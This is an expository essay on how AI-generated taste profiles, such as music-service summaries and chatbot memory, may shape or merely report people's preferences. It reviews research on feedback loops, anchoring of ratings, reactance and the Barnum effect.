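Pagan and colleagues separate feedback loops that change people from those that change only the data about them. A reader's political opinions may shift because of the articles a news service recommends. But the time someone spends on an article also depends on whether the service showed it to them, so the data can change while their interests stay the same. A system's decisions can also prevent it from collecting some data. A hiring program gets performance data only on the applicants the company hires, and a music service gets little data on a listener's taste for folk if it never plays them any.

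A rising accuracy score doesn't prove that a profile is good. The system may have learned more about the listener, but it may also have changed their taste or narrowed the evidence used to check its predictions. Telling these apart requires some idea of what the listener would have picked without the profile.

Designers who try to keep a system from influencing what it measures may have to make it less useful. Ontañón and Zhu built an exercise platform on which people compared their daily steps with those of other users, while software learned whether each person preferred to look at more active or less active people. They left out competition, which is known to motivate exercise, because it would have pushed everyone towards the more active profiles. They concede that this may have made the platform considerably worse at getting people to exercise.

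### Could profiles make people more alike?

A broad label could make people more like others who are given the same label and less like everyone else. Suppose two listeners pick jazz 55% and 85% of the time, and both read "You prefer jazz" and take it to mean 100%. With k and r both at 0.1, they settle at 77.5% and 92.5%, which halves the gap between them. A third listener, who picks jazz 45% of the time and rock the rest, reads "You prefer rock" and falls to 22.5% jazz. The gap between this listener and the first grows from 10 points to 55.

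A bias common to all profiles would push everyone in the same direction. For example, a language model might tend to describe everyone as more adventurous than their record suggests.

Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, study a related problem in a mathematical model of people who use AI to produce things such as texts. Telling the AI what one wants takes effort. People with common tastes accept what it produces by default, people with less common tastes put in some effort to correct it, and those with the most unusual tastes do the work themselves. The results vary less than the users' preferences. If developers train the next AI on these results, the default becomes harder to escape, which the researchers call a "homogenization death spiral". A bias in one direction affects even users who try to correct it.

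These results are about what people produce, and someone can send a bland email without coming to like bland writing. Profiles would make tastes more alike only if readers also adopted the descriptions. But the point about effort probably applies to profiles too. A reader has a reason to correct or ignore a profile that is badly wrong, but may leave a slightly wrong one alone and keep reading it.

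People may also come to describe themselves in the same words while their tastes stay different. In *Technohybridism*, Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) contrast Hacking's loop, in which experts classify people, with the way language models produce new wording that people reuse. They cite Yakura and colleagues, who found that words typical of language models have become more common in unscripted speech since ChatGPT appeared. A profile both classifies its reader and supplies the wording, so two listeners might both start saying they "gravitate toward" jazz while still owning quite different records.

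### How strong are loops in practice?

Schools offer the most thoroughly studied example. Teachers form expectations of their pupils, treat them accordingly, see the results and adjust their expectations. In 2005 the psychologists Lee Jussim and Kent Harber reviewed 35 years of research on whether such expectations are self-fulfilling. They concluded that self-fulfilling effects do occur but are usually small and may be more likely to fade over time than to build up. They also thought that teachers' expectations may predict pupils' results more because they are accurate than because they are self-fulfilling. The effects may be stronger among pupils from stigmatised groups.

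In the jazz calculation, effects that fade suggest that r is large compared with k. That should lower expectations for profiles, since a teacher has authority over a pupil and sees them for most of a year, while many users may rarely open their one-paragraph profile. The comparison is inexact, though, because teachers often keep their expectations to themselves, whereas a profile states its conclusion and the service that provides it also controls much of what the reader hears next. The classroom findings also concern achievement, which depends on ability and teaching as well as on what a pupil wants. A listener needs no skill to change what they play, and one who discovered 1990s alternative rock a month ago has few old habits to return to.

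## The view that the description pulls answers and leaves preferences alone

On a third view, reading "You prefer jazz" changes the jazz listener's answers but not what they play. They still pick jazz 60% of the time, whereas on the first two views they would pick it more often. But when asked to rate jazz from one to ten, they say eight instead of seven, because the sentence is fresh in their mind.

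Hardly anyone has a number in mind for how much they like jazz, so people work one out when asked, and a value they have just seen can affect the result. This view can therefore explain the higher rating without assuming that their taste has changed. The best-known experiments on recommender systems, the software that predicts what people will like, recorded what people said right after seeing a value and did not follow their later choices.

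### Why a number pulls an answer

This pull is anchoring, which may also explain the casino gamblers' prices. In a classic demonstration from 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than a given figure, then asked them to estimate the percentage. People given 65% guessed higher than people given a lower figure.

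*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which pools 2,601 results, found a large effect. Answers given after high and low anchors differ by about 0.8 standard deviations on average, and the difference remains large after correcting for unpublished failures. The effect shrinks or disappears when the anchor is a random number, when it measures something other than what the question asks about, or when people have an incentive to answer well. *Anchoring in economics*, which covers 53 studies of the prices people would pay or accept, found a moderate effect, smaller than early studies had reported.

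One explanation is insufficient adjustment. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) describes this as people starting at the anchor, trying values further and further away, and stopping at the first that seems plausible. A listener who would find any value from six to eight plausible stops at eight when coming down from ten and at six when going up from two. Another explanation is selective recall, in which the anchor brings to mind evidence that fits it. A listener who has just seen a nine remembers the concert they loved but not the album they switched off halfway.

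Stopping too early affects only the number, but selective recall gives the listener a more favorable impression of jazz for a while. They might act on that impression if they chose a record in the next few minutes.

Neither explanation has done well in recent tests. If people adjust step by step, those with less time should end up closer to the anchor, but Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, found no such effect in four studies with 898 people. They also cite failed attempts by other researchers to replicate a key result behind selective recall. A newer theory, scale distortion, described in *Semantic cross-scale numerical anchoring*, is that the anchor changes what the numbers on the scale mean to people but not their impression of the thing itself. That would fit the third view, since the listener would like jazz as much as before and only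 use a different number for it. But in *Anchoring without scale distortion*, anchors still influenced estimates after people had answered twelve other questions about different values on the same scale, which should have reset their sense of the numbers.

So the effect is much better established than its cause. Röseler and colleagues give this view some support, because anchoring vanished in the two studies where people marked a visual scale or chose between two options. Playing a record is also a choice between options, though the people in those studies were making estimates, not expressing tastes.

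### Rating a sitcom after seeing a number

Unlike a guess about the United Nations, how much a person likes a television programme cannot be checked against a correct answer. Gediminas Adomavicius, Jesse Bockstedt, Shawn Curley and Jingjing Zhang tested whether anchoring affects such judgments too. Their conference paper, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (2011), describes three experiments in detail, and they published the work in a journal as *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013).

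In the first, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from one to five stars. Most of them also saw a rating of either 1.5 or 4.5, which the researchers had made up but presented as a recommender system's prediction for them. Some people saw it before the episode and some afterwards. The researchers told others that the system was in an early stage of development and its prediction was tentative.

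| When and how viewers saw the rating | Average after seeing 1.5 | Average after seeing 4.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 | 0.70 |
| After the episode | 2.88 | 3.43 | 0.55 |
| Before, from a "tentative" system | 2.83 | 3.08 | 0.25 |

People who saw no rating gave the episode 3.22 on average.

The timing made no significant difference, which is the best evidence in these experiments for the third view. People who saw the number only after the episode had already enjoyed it or not, so the number must have affected them as they looked back and settled on an answer.

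With the tentative system, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that the pull depends partly on how reliable people think the system is, so it is not purely an automatic response to seeing a number. Viewers may treat the prediction as advice about which rating would suit them. But with about 30 people in each group, the drop from 0.70 to 0.25 could be due to chance.

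The second experiment used a real recommender. For each of 197 people, it chose a programme they had not seen and predicted their rating. The researchers then showed each person the unaltered prediction, one raised by 1.5 stars, one lowered by 1.5 stars, or no prediction. On average, viewers who saw the raised prediction rated the programme 0.40 stars above the system's real prediction, and those who saw the lowered one rated it 0.12 below. The unaltered prediction had no visible effect, since viewers who saw it rated the programme 0.13 stars above it, compared with 0.14 for those who saw no prediction.

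The third experiment used jokes so that each of its 61 participants could rate many items. After rating 50 jokes, they rated 40 more, each shown with a prediction. The researchers had altered the predictions for 30 of those 40 jokes.

| Change to the displayed prediction | −1.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | None | +0.5 | +1.0 | +1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating minus the real prediction | −0.53 | −0.41 | −0.23 | −0.20 | +0.07 | +0.28 | +0.53 |

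In the joke experiment, each star of alteration moved ratings by about 0.35 stars, and the relationship was roughly linear in both directions. The correlation between the alteration and a person's ratings averaged 0.37 but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87, so some people hardly responded or even moved slightly the other way. The effect was smaller in the two television experiments, where the gaps work out at about 0.23 and 0.17 stars per star of alteration.

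Many websites show an average rating from other customers instead of a personal prediction. In *Effects of Personalized Recommendations Versus Aggregate Ratings on Post-Consumption Preference Responses*, the same team found that the two bias people's ratings by a similar amount when shown alone. When they are shown together, the bias does not grow, and the personal prediction tends to dominate. Like a personal prediction, an AI-written profile is about one person, so it may influence that person more than general praise for jazz would.

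### The pull as an equation

A simple equation sums up the third view:

report = preference + a × (shown value − preference) + noise

Here a is the strength of the pull. If a is 0, the shown value has no effect, and if a is 1, people repeat it. The noise stands for everything else that makes answers vary. Suppose the listener's real liking for an album is 3 stars and the service predicts 4.5. If a is 0.35, the value from the joke experiment, and we ignore the noise, the listener reports 3 + 0.35 × 1.5, or about 3.5 stars. If the service had predicted 1.5, they would have reported about 2.5.

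An accurate prediction should have no effect, because the difference in the brackets is then zero. The results of the second television experiment fit this well. The joke results fit less well, since people rated the jokes slightly lower when shown an accurate prediction (−0.20) than when shown none (−0.04).

The equation also limits how much anchoring can explain. A listener whose liking for jazz is 7 out of 10 would report 8.05 even after seeing a 10. If they report 9, then probably either something besides anchoring raised their answer or anchoring affects them much more than it affects the average person.

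However, ratings alone cannot show that the equation is right, because it assumes that the preference does not change. If the listener came to like the album half a star more and reported this honestly, the ratings would be the same. The researchers themselves took their results as evidence that preferences are malleable.

### When the answer costs money

The evidence hardest to reconcile with this view comes from a later experiment by the same team, described in the review *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (2022). People could buy digital songs by naming their own price, up to 99 cents. When the researchers raised the displayed rating by one star, people were willing to pay almost 20% more, even when they had to listen to a sample first. They were spending real money, and because they saw stars but answered in cents, they cannot have been repeating a number from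 the same scale.

A defender of the view could point to the casino gamblers, whose prices often contradicted their choices. People also construct a price when asked for one, and it can change while their choices stay the same. That is a fair reply, but the rating led the song buyers to pay more, even if their taste in music never changed. An effect on answers can therefore be harmful.

### How pulled answers mislead the system

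Services use ratings to check their predictions and to train the next version of the software. Anchored ratings interfere with both, a problem the review calls "preference pollution".

In the album example, the service predicted 4.5 stars for an album the listener values at 3, an error of 1.5 stars. But the listener reported about 3.5, so the error looks like only about 1 star. With a = 0.35, every error looks 35% smaller than it is, which makes the service's predictions seem more accurate than they are. The same false improvement appeared when the profile changed the listener's habits, but here neither their taste nor their habits have changed.

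Answers pulled toward a prediction can also make different people look alike. Suppose a second listener values the album at 3.8 stars, but the service predicts 3 and the listener reports about 3.5, like the first listener. Software that recommends what people with matching ratings like will treat the two listeners as more similar than they are.

If the service kept asking the first listener about the same album, and used their last answer as its next prediction, their ratings would fall from 3.5 to 3.2 to 3.1, approaching the true value of 3. But people seldom rate the same album repeatedly, and meanwhile the inflated rating affects predictions for other albums and other listeners. *Longitudinal Impact of Preference Biases on Recommender Systems' Performance* simulates this process. Over time, the predictions became less accurate, and what users consumed became less relevant and less varied.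 Large biases did disproportionately more damage, and the harm was greater for less popular or less distinctive items.

A service that knew *a* and had stored the number it displayed could solve the equation for the preference, but in practice *a* differs from person to person. *Deconvolving Feedback Loops* (2017) sets out assumptions under which software can use ratings alone to separate true ratings from those a recommender induced. The simulation study, however, concludes that past ratings alone are unlikely to be enough.

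Profiles based on listening logs should be affected less, because the logs record what people play, not what they say. But Spotify also accepts written notes, and ChatGPT builds its memory from conversations, so what people say about themselves goes directly into the next description. A user who has just read that they dislike crowded restaurants may repeat this in a chat the same evening. The remark would look like new evidence, although the user was only repeating the system's summary.

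### From stars to sentences

All these experiments used numbers, and a written profile may not contain any. In *Effects of Personalized and Aggregate Top-N Recommendation Lists on User Preference Ratings* (2021), Adomavicius and colleagues tested lists of the items that a system ranked highest for a person. Over three experiments, the lists caused no discernible bias in people's ratings, but the bias returned when the researchers added predicted ratings to the items.

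"You prefer jazz" resembles such a list because it indicates that jazz suits the listener but not how much they should like it. If the finding applies here too, the plain sentence should barely affect their rating.

Other wording does suggest an amount. "Strongly" suggests the top of a scale, and "always" suggests a share close to 100%. Someone who reads "You strongly prefer jazz" may take it to mean a nine when asked for a rating, and that nine could then work like a displayed rating. With a = 0.35, a reader whose real liking is 7 would report 7.7. Another reader with the same liking might take "strongly" to mean 7.5 and report about 7.2. Researchers cannot read these values off the screen because each reader supplies their own.

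The order of items could matter too, because a profile that mentions jazz before folk seems to rank jazz higher. The list experiments make a strong effect of order less likely, but they did not isolate it, because they compared lists that people knew to be top recommendations with unlabeled lists.

A written description probably pulls ratings less than a number would, because people have to translate its words into a number. The same team found more bias when a prediction appeared in the format people used to answer, and in the wider research, anchors have weaker effects when they measure something different from the question. But selective recall could make a description more influential than a number, since "You reach for piano trios late at night" could bring particular evenings to mind and "4.5 stars" could not. A description might therefore remind people of reasons to like jazz even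 if it is a poor anchor for their ratings.

The 2022 review lists text as a topic for future research, along with how long the bias lasts. A direct test would give people the same profile with either "strongly" or "slightly" in one sentence, then record both their ratings and what they play.

If the description changes only people's answers, the two groups should differ in their ratings but not in their plays. The effect also should not spread to choices that have little to do with the question. The listener might rate jazz higher but would be no keener to buy a ticket to a jazz club or donate to a music school. Identity uptake predicts that the listener would be keener to do these things, just as people who saw the environmental ad wanted to give more to an environmental cause.

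The effect should also fade quickly. A listener who rates again a week later, without seeing the profile, has the same taste as before and should return to about seven. However, they may remember saying eight and repeat it to be consistent. Their ratings could then stay high for weeks without any change in what they like.

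## The view that people push back

The jazz listener may also resist the description. They might type a correction into the profile's comment box, or skip jazz tracks they would normally enjoy. Psychologists have two theories of such resistance. One is that people are defending their freedom to choose, and the other is that they are defending their existing view of themselves. Even an accurate description can feel like a limit on someone's freedom, but a description threatens their view of themselves only if it seems wrong to them.

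### Defending freedom or defending a self-image

Jack Brehm introduced reactance theory in 1966. *A 50-Year Review of Psychological Reactance Theory* (Rosenberg and Siegel, 2018) describes reactance as the motivation people feel to restore a freedom that has been threatened or taken away. The threatened option often becomes more attractive, and people may turn against whoever threatened it.

Fitzsimons and Lehmann (2004), in *Reactance to Recommendations*, retell Brehm's example of Mr. Smith, who often plays golf on Sunday afternoons but sometimes putters in his workshop instead. One Sunday, Mrs. Smith tells him he has to play golf because she needs him out of the house. He would probably have chosen golf anyway, but it now appeals to him less, and he prefers the workshop. The listener could react the same way to "You prefer jazz," because putting on a jazz record would now feel like doing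 what the app expects.

Brehm found that people showed more reactance when the threatened option was attractive and when the restriction seemed aimed at them personally. An order from a boss, for example, provokes more reactance than a shop running out of an ice cream flavor. A profile is personal, but it doesn't forbid anything.

The psychologist William Swann developed the theory of self-verification, which holds that people want others to see them as they see themselves. In *The self and identity negotiation*, Swann (2005) reports that people seek evaluations that confirm even their negative self-views, including from spouses and employers. People use their self-views to make sense of the world and to decide what to attempt, so someone who knows they are bad at maths has a practical reason not to let a compliment change their mind.

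On this theory, listeners who already think of themselves as jazz fans would welcome "You prefer jazz", while listeners who think their taste is narrow would dispute "You are an adventurous listener", even though it is flattering.

### Choosing what the experts advised against

Fitzsimons and Lehmann ran four experiments with students at the University of Pennsylvania. In three of them, students compared four invented granola bars. Bar C had the best taste score and bar A the fewest calories, and almost everyone in the first experiment chose one of these two. Before choosing, each student read a recommendation for or against one of the bars.

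In the first experiment, with 130 students, the recommendation came either from *Health and Fitness* magazine or from an ordinary shopper at a taste test. The shopper's opinion made no significant difference. When the magazine recommended bar C, 71% of students chose it, but when it recommended against bar C, 93% did. Each group had only about 16 students, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

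The other three experiments tested whether reactance was the cause. In the second, with 90 students, some learned that they might later receive the bar they chose, and the rest learned that they might receive a bar picked at random. In the third and fourth, with 119 and 99 students, everyone filled in a questionnaire about how readily they feel reactance. The fourth used cars instead of granola bars, with advice from *Car and Driver*.

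| Experiment | Students | Chose the attractive option when experts recommended it | Chose it when experts recommended against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granola bars | Might receive the bar they chose | 65% | 95% |
| Granola bars | Might receive a random bar | 75% | 44% |
| Granola bars | High reactance | 53% | 79% |
| Granola bars | Low reactance | 63% | 36% |
| Cars | High reactance | 47% | 92% |
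| Cars | Low reactance | 53% | 52% |

The comparison with the random bar is the best evidence that freedom matters. The magazine contradicted both groups equally, so students who only wanted to defend their own judgment should have stuck with bar C either way. But students defied the magazine only when their choice could affect what they received. Students with a real choice may also have thought harder about it, but interest in the product, which Fitzsimons and Lehmann measured in the last two experiments, did not explain the results.

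The questionnaire results suggest that people differ a great deal in how they respond to advice. In the third experiment, students prone to reactance defied the magazine and the others tended to follow it, so overall about 58% chose bar C whatever the magazine advised.

In the second experiment, students who chose freely against the advice found the decision harder and less satisfying, but were also more confident that they had chosen correctly. A listener who avoids jazz because of a profile may likewise feel sure the decision was entirely their own.

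Every group received a recommendation, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from defying criticism and how much from resisting praise. Fitzsimons and Lehmann also inferred what students liked from earlier tests instead of asking each of them. Advice against a favorite option is also unlike most profiles, which match what a person has already chosen.

Mr. Smith's case is closer to a profile. The experiments include a rough test of it, because some students read praise for the option that most people probably preferred. If agreement provokes defiance, students prone to reactance should have chosen that option less often than other students did. They did, by about nine points for the granola bar and six for the car, but neither difference was statistically significant. So the evidence that people defy advice is much stronger when they disagree with it than when they agree.

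### When people can answer back

In 1982 Swann and Hill gave people feedback that contradicted how they saw themselves, for example by telling those who thought of themselves as dominant that they seemed submissive. Some people then had a chance to prove the feedback wrong through their behavior. They took it, and afterwards rated themselves much as before. The others shifted their self-ratings towards the feedback. Swann and Hill distinguish passing fluctuations in self-ratings from lasting changes, so this shift may have been temporary.

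If the result carries over to profiles, an edit button may protect readers' views of themselves as well as improve the system's data. A listener who disagrees with "You prefer jazz" but can't correct it may gradually come to see themselves that way. Typing a correction might prevent this, but the people in the experiment were answering another person. Typing into a box may not have the same effect, especially at Spotify, where the disputed sentence stays until the system next writes the profile.

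An edit button would help someone in Mr. Smith's position less, because the description is already correct. The wording may matter more to them. Zemack-Rugar, Moore and Fitzsimons (2017) report that ads with assertive language, such as "Call now", provoke more reactance in people who are committed to a brand than in people who are not. By analogy, "You always choose jazz" might annoy a devoted fan more than a casual listener. "You have played a lot of jazz this month" gives the same evidence without implying what the listener will do next.

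### Being watched while deciding

People may also object to being observed, which a profile requires. Zwebner and Schrift gave each student a dollar to keep or to spend on small items at a nearby table, for ten cents each. A stranger secretly working with the researchers either watched the students at the table, stood there facing away, or waited where they would announce their decision. Students more often kept the whole dollar when the stranger watched them decide.

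In another study, students entered a raffle for a T-shirt and could choose the standard university design or create their own. Those who expected a research assistant to watch them create their own design were more likely to choose the standard one. Online, people disliked platforms that tracked how they reached a decision more than platforms that tracked only the decision.

*On My Own*, a 2020 journal article covering eight studies, attributes the aversion to a threatened sense of autonomy. Watching people live threatened that sense, but recording them for later review did not do so in the same way. A music profile based on last month's plays should therefore bother people less than a chatbot's memory, since they often type half-formed thoughts to a chatbot while they are still deciding.

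The stranger had not suggested what to buy, so the students had no suggestion to defy. They escaped by not choosing or by taking the default. In a music app, the default is often whatever the service has queued next. A listener who feels watched and stops searching for music might therefore hear more of what the system already predicts they like.

### Learning that a program can predict the choice

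A profile can also suggest to people that they are predictable. *Consumer Choice and Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (André, Carmon and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment by Rom Schrift and others that tested how this belief affects choices. People who believed that a computer program could predict their choices from their measured preferences chose options they liked less. Those who believed it could only determine how consistent their choices were with those preferences kept choosing their favorites. When the researchers asked people to rank the options instead of choosing one, believing they were predictable made no difference.

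This would be the most relevant experiment on defiance if the full results were available. But the review gives no sample size or percentages, and cites only a talk at a 2017 symposium in Munich. The study does not appear to have come out in a journal since, so it is weak evidence.

A 1975 study by Hannah and colleagues found something similar with matters of taste, according to the summary in *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?* (Gorny, Groos and Strobel, 2024). People took a personality test and then chose between pairs of card designs. Partway through, the researchers claimed that the test had predicted the remaining choices, and described its accuracy as low, medium or high. People who heard that the accuracy was medium or high chose against the predictions more often than those who heard that it was low. In the sitcom experiment, by contrast, greater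 credibility seemed to strengthen the pull of a displayed rating.

Gorny and colleagues tested real AI predictions on 754 people, who each decided how much of a sum of money to give to a stranger. The software used details such as age and education to predict whether a person would give at most a quarter, between a quarter and a half, or more. People who saw their prediction did not stray significantly further from the predicted range than people who saw none, but they gave less on average, 31.5% of the money compared with 35.8%. Among people who scored high on a reactance questionnaire, those who saw a prediction gave amounts further below their predicted range, by about 3.6 percentage points.

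Defiance is only one possible explanation for this. The researchers showed some people no prediction and told them a human expert had decided against showing it. These people gave only about 29%, although they had no prediction to defy. People may also have given less to keep more money. André and colleagues cite research in which weakening people's belief in free will made them less helpful, so a prediction might make people less generous without making them want to prove it wrong.

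Other people seem to go along with a predictor. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four studies with 1,305 people, most of whom played a game with two boxes. Box A held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted that the player would take only box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only box B. In the first study, 41% of players still took only box B, compared with 26% when a random wheel had determined its contents. They gave up the extra dollar, apparently because they felt that the AI would have predicted their choice correctly. Players' beliefs about free will were unrelated to their choices.

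These players did not know what the AI had predicted, so they could not deliberately do the opposite. The last study is a better test because its 201 players saw the prediction after each of five rounds. For some of them, the AI always predicted that they would take only box B. They could have proved it wrong and earned an extra dollar by taking both, but the share who took only box B stayed about the same. This is evidence against a strong general urge to defy predictors, though people may care less about being predictable in a box game than in their taste in music.

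### Defiance is also a form of influence

If the listener plays less jazz because of the profile, the profile has still changed their behavior. If it had read "You prefer rock", they would have avoided rock instead. Someone who knew this could steer the listener toward a preference by describing them as having the opposite one. Therapists have used a similar method, telling a patient to keep up an unwanted habit in the hope that the patient will rebel and drop it. *Reactance Theory*, an encyclopedia entry, notes that psychologists have used the theory to explain desired behavior changes in therapy.

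In the earlier calculation of weekly jazz shares, defiance makes the profile's pull, k, negative. If k is −0.1, the listener moves away from the profile by a tenth of the gap each week, while old habits draw them back with a strength of 0.3. Their share of jazz falls from 60% to 56% in the first week and drops below half in the fourth. If the profile never changed, the share would settle at 40%. But the system would probably stop writing "You prefer jazz" once jazz made up less than half of their plays. If it switched to "You prefer rock", the listener would have a new description to defy and might go back to jazz, and their log would then show shifts in taste that the profile had caused.

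The listener's preference for jazz may or may not have changed. In Schrift's experiment, people chose options they liked less but ranked the options as before, which suggests that they acted against their preferences without changing them. The anchoring view describes the reverse, where people's answers change but their choices stay the same. Brehm's theory also allows for a real change in preference, since an option becomes more attractive when people feel they might lose it. Mr. Smith now prefers his workshop to golf, so he isn't going there only to make a point. A system that learns from listening logs would record less jazz whether or not the listener's preference had changed.

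### Does a profile put enough pressure on people?

Reactance may need more pressure than a profile exerts. The magazines in the granola and car experiments gave strong advice that nobody had asked for, whereas a listener usually has to open their profile to read it. Many attempts at influence provoke no defiance, for instance because people trust the source or don't care much about the subject. A statement like "You prefer jazz" is also at most an implied threat to a listener's freedom. *The effect of implied threats to behavioural freedoms*, a master's thesis from Memorial University of Newfoundland, describes two experiments on such threats. Its main analysis did not support the prediction that people's attitudes would move away from the threatening message.

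The effect may also be brief. Fitzsimons and Lehmann recorded choices immediately after the advice, and Gorny and colleagues recorded a single decision, so neither experiment can show whether people would still push back a week later.

Recent research supports the theory outside commands and bans. *Pushing Reactance Theory* (Zhou, Li and Dillard, 2025) tested it on advice in an online experiment with 955 people and found that it explained their responses better than the alternatives. This makes reactance to milder forms of influence more plausible, but advice recommends a course of action, which a description of someone's preferences need not do.

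The objection is strongest for a profile on a settings page and weaker where the service brings up the description itself. In OpenAI's sample conversation, the user asked for help with a trip, and the assistant, unprompted, reminded them that they dislike "cramped solo seating" and advised them where not to eat. That is close to the unsolicited recommendations that students defied. Self-verification does not depend on pressure, so a listener who opens their profile out of curiosity and finds a mistake still has a reason to dispute it.

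## The view that a profile mostly tells people what they already prefer

The jazz listener might also read "You prefer jazz", agree, and go on as before. On this view, a good profile works like a bank statement. People may be surprised to see how much they spend in restaurants, but the statement doesn't make them enjoy eating out more.

A profile that only informs can still be useful. Suppose the listener believes that about 40% of what they play is jazz, then reads in the profile that it is 60%. They now give a more accurate answer when someone asks what they listen to, though they want the same music as before. Anchoring could also change their answer without changing what they play, but its effect should fade, while they may remember a fact they have learned about themselves.

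This can happen often only if people are fairly often wrong about their own preferences and the profile is right where they are wrong.

### What people say they want and what they choose

Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, asked 50 people who handle email at work when they would want an AI to draft a reply. The study used 16 scenarios that varied in urgency, the effort a reply would take, the importance of the sender, and whether the request was routine or new. Each person saw 15 pairs of scenarios and picked the email in each pair that they would rather have help with. At the end, participants ranked the four factors by importance.

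On average, people ranked urgency first, but urgency had no detectable effect on their choices. Effort had the largest effect. The researchers then turned the rankings and the choices into simple rules and compared how well each predicted what people picked.

| Where the weights came from | Urgency | Effort | Sender | Routine or new | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's rankings | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 57.7% |
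| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |
| People's choices | 0% | 55% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 61.3% |

So ignoring what people said about their priorities worked slightly better than using it. Lai and colleagues suggest that urgent emails are stressful and therefore easy to remember, and that "I had a deadline" sounds more professional than "I didn't want to do the work". Consistent with this account, people mentioned urgency in 20% of the reasons they gave while choosing, but in 66% of their comments afterwards.

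A profile could have told these people, "You want help with replies that take a lot of work, whether or not they are urgent." That would have been true of the group and new to many of its members. Lai and colleagues recommend showing users the preferences their behavior reveals, partly because users misjudge what they prefer. They leave open whether seeing the pattern would change what people choose next.

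The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. People ranked urgency and effort almost equally, at 2.06 and 2.18 on average, so weights of 40% and 30% exaggerate the difference. The best rule's weights also came from the same choices it then predicted. And the researchers themselves judged whether each scenario seemed urgent, so participants may have found some of the emails less urgent than the researchers did.

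That last problem can make people look more ignorant of themselves than they are. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analyzed a public dataset in which 1,396 people said how much seven qualities, such as creativity and factual accuracy, mattered to them in an AI's answers, then rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models. Chen and colleagues first measured the qualities with features that software can count, such as varied vocabulary for creativity. On average, they found no reliable link between what people said mattered and what they rated highly.

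They then measured each quality by how other participants had perceived the models. This time, people who said they cared about a quality gave higher ratings to models that others saw as strong on it. The participants had apparently known something about their own priorities that the word counts had not captured.

It was much harder to tell from people's priorities which concrete features they preferred. Longer answers got higher ratings, and length was more strongly associated with ratings than any other feature the researchers measured, although the survey hadn't asked about it. But people who had asked in writing for shorter answers gave length less weight in later conversations. It seems people can often say what they want from a particular answer, even if their general priorities don't show it.

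A profile could fill that gap with a sentence such as "You tend to prefer longer answers" if the system had enough evidence, but this dataset would not have provided enough. People had a median of six conversations each, and estimates of what a person rewarded in one half of their conversations barely matched estimates from the other half. A model ranked 65.8% of answer pairs correctly, and the most useful personal information raised that share by only 0.13 percentage points. A better model of people in general, with no personal information, raised it by 1.11 points. A chatbot that described someone's tastes after six conversations might therefore describe little more than the average user. A music service with years of listening records has far more evidence about each person.

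### Do people recognize themselves?

*Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation* (Sguerra, Epure and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test for music, conducted at the streaming service Deezer with 64 of its employees. Three language models each wrote four profiles of every participant, covering the past 30, 90, 180 and 365 days. Each profile drew on 15 of the person's most played tracks. Participants read their 12 profiles in random order, mixed with five profiles of other people, and rated from one to seven how well each matched their taste.

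Participants rated their own profiles higher than strangers' profiles. The length of the listening period made no significant difference, but the choice of language model did. Profiles by Meta's Llama scored highest. They often named particular artists, despite instructions not to focus on names, and some participants liked that. The paper includes profiles of one listener that three models wrote from the same 15 tracks. Google Gemini's scored seven and the other two scored four each, so whether people recognize themselves in a profile depends on the writing as well as the facts.

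People with narrow tastes rated their profiles higher, probably because 15 tracks can cover a narrow taste better than a broad one. Profiles with more rap scored lower and those with more metal scored higher, even after the researchers adjusted for how much of each genre people usually played.

Participants' comments show that a listening log can miss preferences people already know they have. One person said they listened to a lot of reggae, but it did not appear in their profile. Another complained that the profiles picked up genres they didn't care about from a single track they had played often. The same person was sad to see no carioca funk or Afrobeat, which they love but seldom stream because they don't know how to find good tracks.

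Values are harder to check than musical taste because nobody keeps a log of them. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, had 20 people chat for about a month with a bot called Day. Its instructions were to act like a curious friend and did not mention values. Participants then filled in a 57-question survey covering 19 values, and an AI answered the same survey for each of them, using only their chats.

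The AI's answers were within one point of the participant's on a six-point scale 64% of the time. This measure is lenient, because an AI that answered "four" to every question would also have been within one point whenever a participant answered three, four or five. The AI tended to overestimate how much people valued self-direction, meaning freedom to think and act for themselves, and to underestimate how much they valued tradition. Yun and colleagues suspect that this bias came from the model's training data.

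When participants compared two unlabeled charts of their values, 15 preferred the one from their own survey and five preferred the AI's. Some of the five had good reasons. One realized from the AI's explanations that she had misread survey questions about leadership. As this view describes, the AI had corrected her report of values she already held.

In a more worrying case, a participant had rated the importance of a secure and stable country five out of six. The AI rated it two because the subject had never come up in his chats. After reading the AI's explanation, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." He may have learned something about himself, but the AI had treated his silence as indifference, and he may have given up a value he held because the explanation was fluent.

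By the end, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values. This result is better evidence of how convincing the demonstration was than of how accurate it was.

Facts such as age can be checked more strictly. Yu, Simón and Wilson, in *The Neighborhood* (2026), had people spend at least five minutes on an imitation social network, then showed 218 of them a report of what an AI had inferred about them. According to the participants' records, the AI was right about gender 78% of the time and about age 43% of the time. Some people were happy that it had guessed they were younger than they were.

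### A description that fits everyone

People's fondness for flattering errors is part of the Barnum effect, the tendency to accept vague or flattering descriptions as accurate about oneself when they would fit almost anyone. The classic demonstration is *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (Forer, 1949). Forer gave 39 psychology students a questionnaire about their hobbies, reading and ambitions. A week later he gave each student a typed personality sketch with their name on it. All the sketches were identical, and most of the 13 statements came from a newsstand astrology book.

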